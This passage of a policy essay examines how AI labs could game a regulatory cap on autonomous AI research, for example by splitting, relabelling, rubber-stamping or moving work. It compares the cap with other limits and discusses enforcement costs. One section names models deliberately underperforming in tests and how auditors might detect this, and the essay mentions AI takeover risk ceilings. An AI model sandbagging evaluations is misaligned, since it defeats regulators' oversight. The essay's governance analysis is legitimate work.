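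If informed people can disagree about whether a company has doubled its pace, they will also disagree about whether a lab's autonomous share is 39% or 42%. A regulator could reduce the room for favourable wording by fixing the method in advance and requiring the lab to report a range. It should also be wary of relying on staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

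Outside assessment on this scale is affordable. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks comes to about 1,100 hours. A regulator could do as much at five labs every quarter with around a dozen full-time staff, provided it could hire people with the right skills.

### Using several indicators at once

Gaming one figure often makes another look worse. Adding trivial tasks lowers the counted share but also lowers the average time per review. Merging autonomous items raises the agent time per item. Similarly, Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together because no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

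Using more indicators also produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks five independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of flagging an honest lab in a given quarter. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

so an honest lab would come under suspicion almost once a year. If the regulator acted only when two or more indicators raised a flag, the figure would fall to 2.3%. A lab whose gaming gave each indicator a 50% chance of raising a flag would still trigger an inspection 81% of the time.

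Real indicators are not fully independent. Three figures calculated from the same review log all fail if the lab falsifies the log. The regulator would do better to combine sources that different people control, such as payroll, the billing system for chips and the code repository. It could also vary which indicators it examines closely each quarter and announce the choice afterwards. That would be unfair if a flag led directly to a fine, but it is reasonable if a flag only leads to an inspection.

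### Judging substance over form

No list of indicators or definitions will cover every scheme. US tax law handles this problem partly through the economic substance doctrine, which lets courts ignore arrangements that do nothing but save tax. The doctrine grew out of cases such as *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer created a company, used it to transfer shares at a lower tax rate and dissolved it within days. She had followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganisations, but the Supreme Court held that no real reorganisation had taken place.

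Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If a transaction fails either requirement, the taxpayer owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts.

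An autonomy cap could include a similar clause, saying that no arrangement lowers the counted share unless it materially changes how much people direct or check the work. Splitting 400 reviewed items into 900, clicking "continue" every four hours, or sending 334 experiments to a sister company would then not lower the share, and the regulator would recalculate it as 60%. Hiring a contractor whose engineers checked the work would satisfy the clause.

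Copying the tax test in full would be a mistake, though. An honest lab might hire 20 reviewers only to meet the cap. This would change its research in the way the regulator wanted, but the lab would fail a test that required some other purpose. Purpose is more useful for deciding whom to punish. A lab that makes small code changes because they are easier to read has done nothing wrong, even if this lowers its counted share. The regulator could correct the figure without penalising the lab and reserve fines for cases with evidence of intent, such as an email telling staff to split tasks before the quarterly report.

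A clause like this would give a regulator some power to act against lawful avoidance, which even a very large penalty for fraud can't deter. But it would also make labs less certain about what the law allows. The 2010 law leaves the courts to decide which transactions the doctrine applies to, so a taxpayer may learn the answer only after an expensive dispute. Similarly, a lab that reorganised its teams in January might learn in October that the regulator considered the change meaningless and that the lab had been over the cap all year. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by giving advance rulings and publishing worked examples, but each published example would also help labs work out how far they could go without breaking the rule.

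### Would a different limit be harder to game?

The AI Futures Project considered how companies might get around each of its proposals for slowing AI progress. An autonomy cap shares some of these weaknesses and has others of its own.

| Limit | What an auditor has to establish | How a company might game it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute for customers and safety research | What each large job was for | Generate training data in advance; book capabilities work as safety work |
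| Minimum age for models used in AI research | Which activity counts as AI research | Describe research as something else |
| Maximum capability for those models | How capable a model is | Make the model underperform in tests |
| Maximum level of risk | How dangerous the company's plans are | Put pressure on the assessors |
| Autonomy cap | Which work counts, and whether a person materially directed or checked it | Split, relabel, rubber-stamp or move the work |

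AI Futures Project notes that even under the strictest compute minimum, which would have companies use all their chips to serve customers, a company could generate training data before the rule began and use it after the rule ended. For the safety minimum, the group proposes starting at about 5% of compute, which is low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. Publishing the safety research would discourage such misuse, but it might also lead companies to keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments, making the research less relevant.

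A rule that allowed only models at least nine months old to do AI research would require auditors to decide when a model was doing such research. AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to game. A company might also keep updating an old model and claim that its age had not changed.

The group thinks an auditor could probably detect deliberate underperformance. The auditor could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged. It could also use AI systems to search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to do badly. Private benchmarks would make it harder to prepare for the test.

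Limits on risk come closest to what a regulator cares about and depend most on judgement. As an illustration, AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of about 1% a month for each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies over 18 months, that adds up to

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

which is roughly the risk that the group thinks the US could achieve by regulating alone while staying ahead of China. A company that talked its assessors down from 1.3% to 0.9% would comply without changing anything, and no log could prove them wrong. Averaging several assessors' estimates would help only if the company couldn't persuade them all.

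Compute minimums are probably the hardest of these limits to game, but they would let agents do all of the remaining research alone. A regulator that wants people to understand and control the work has to measure human involvement, which is harder than measuring chips.

### Precise rules or judgement?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over red lines. One, a forecaster at a nonprofit, warned that concrete red lines drift away from the danger and called this "an inherent struggle". Google's three-round measure illustrates the problem, because empty messages can change the count without making the research safer.

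Others worried that a fixed limit would be too rigid. One researcher at a frontier company said that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits. Under a pure reporting rule, a lab would have less reason to game its autonomous share, because no share would break the rule, but it would also have no obligation to lower that share.

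The argument for precise rules is that they depend less on trusting the people who enforce them. A former frontier-lab researcher described red lines to Field and colleagues as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". AI Futures Project similarly argues that if a government official takes a bribe to ignore a breach of a compute limit, others can still check whether the breach occurred, whereas a bribed assessor can claim to have made an honest judgement. A hostile government could also use a vague standard to punish a company it disliked.

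The interviews can't show how common each view is, since the researchers did not choose participants at random and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The arguments are partly compatible. A regulator could use a precise count to decide when to investigate and a standard such as "materially checked" to decide what the true share was. Comprehension audits could add evidence about whether people understood the work. Officials would still need good judgement, but the precise count would make it harder for them to ignore an obvious problem, and publishing their reasons would make it harder for them to single out one company.

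### The burden on honest labs

Honest labs would bear much of the burden of catching dishonest ones. They would have to keep complete logs, record who checked what, and answer questions about ordinary changes in how they work. Suppose each inspection takes 300 hours of a lab's time. If any one of five flags could trigger an inspection, false alarms would take up about 68 hours of an honest lab's time each quarter, on average. Requiring two flags would reduce that to about seven hours.

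Time-tracking software could also raise privacy concerns among employees, as Chan and colleagues note, and some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcing red lines would require unjustifiable surveillance. If most labs already record screens and keystrokes, an autonomy cap might add little new recording, but employees may feel differently about a government inspector watching. The regulator could look only at recordings of work on AI models and delete them after checking the quarter's report.

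A fixed amount of paperwork would burden small developers most. Five hundred hours a quarter is about 0.1% of the working time of 1,000 researchers, but almost 5% for a team of 20. Exempting small developers would remove that burden, but a large lab could then pay exempt firms to do its autonomous research. The exemption would therefore have to exclude any work they did for a lab subject to the cap.
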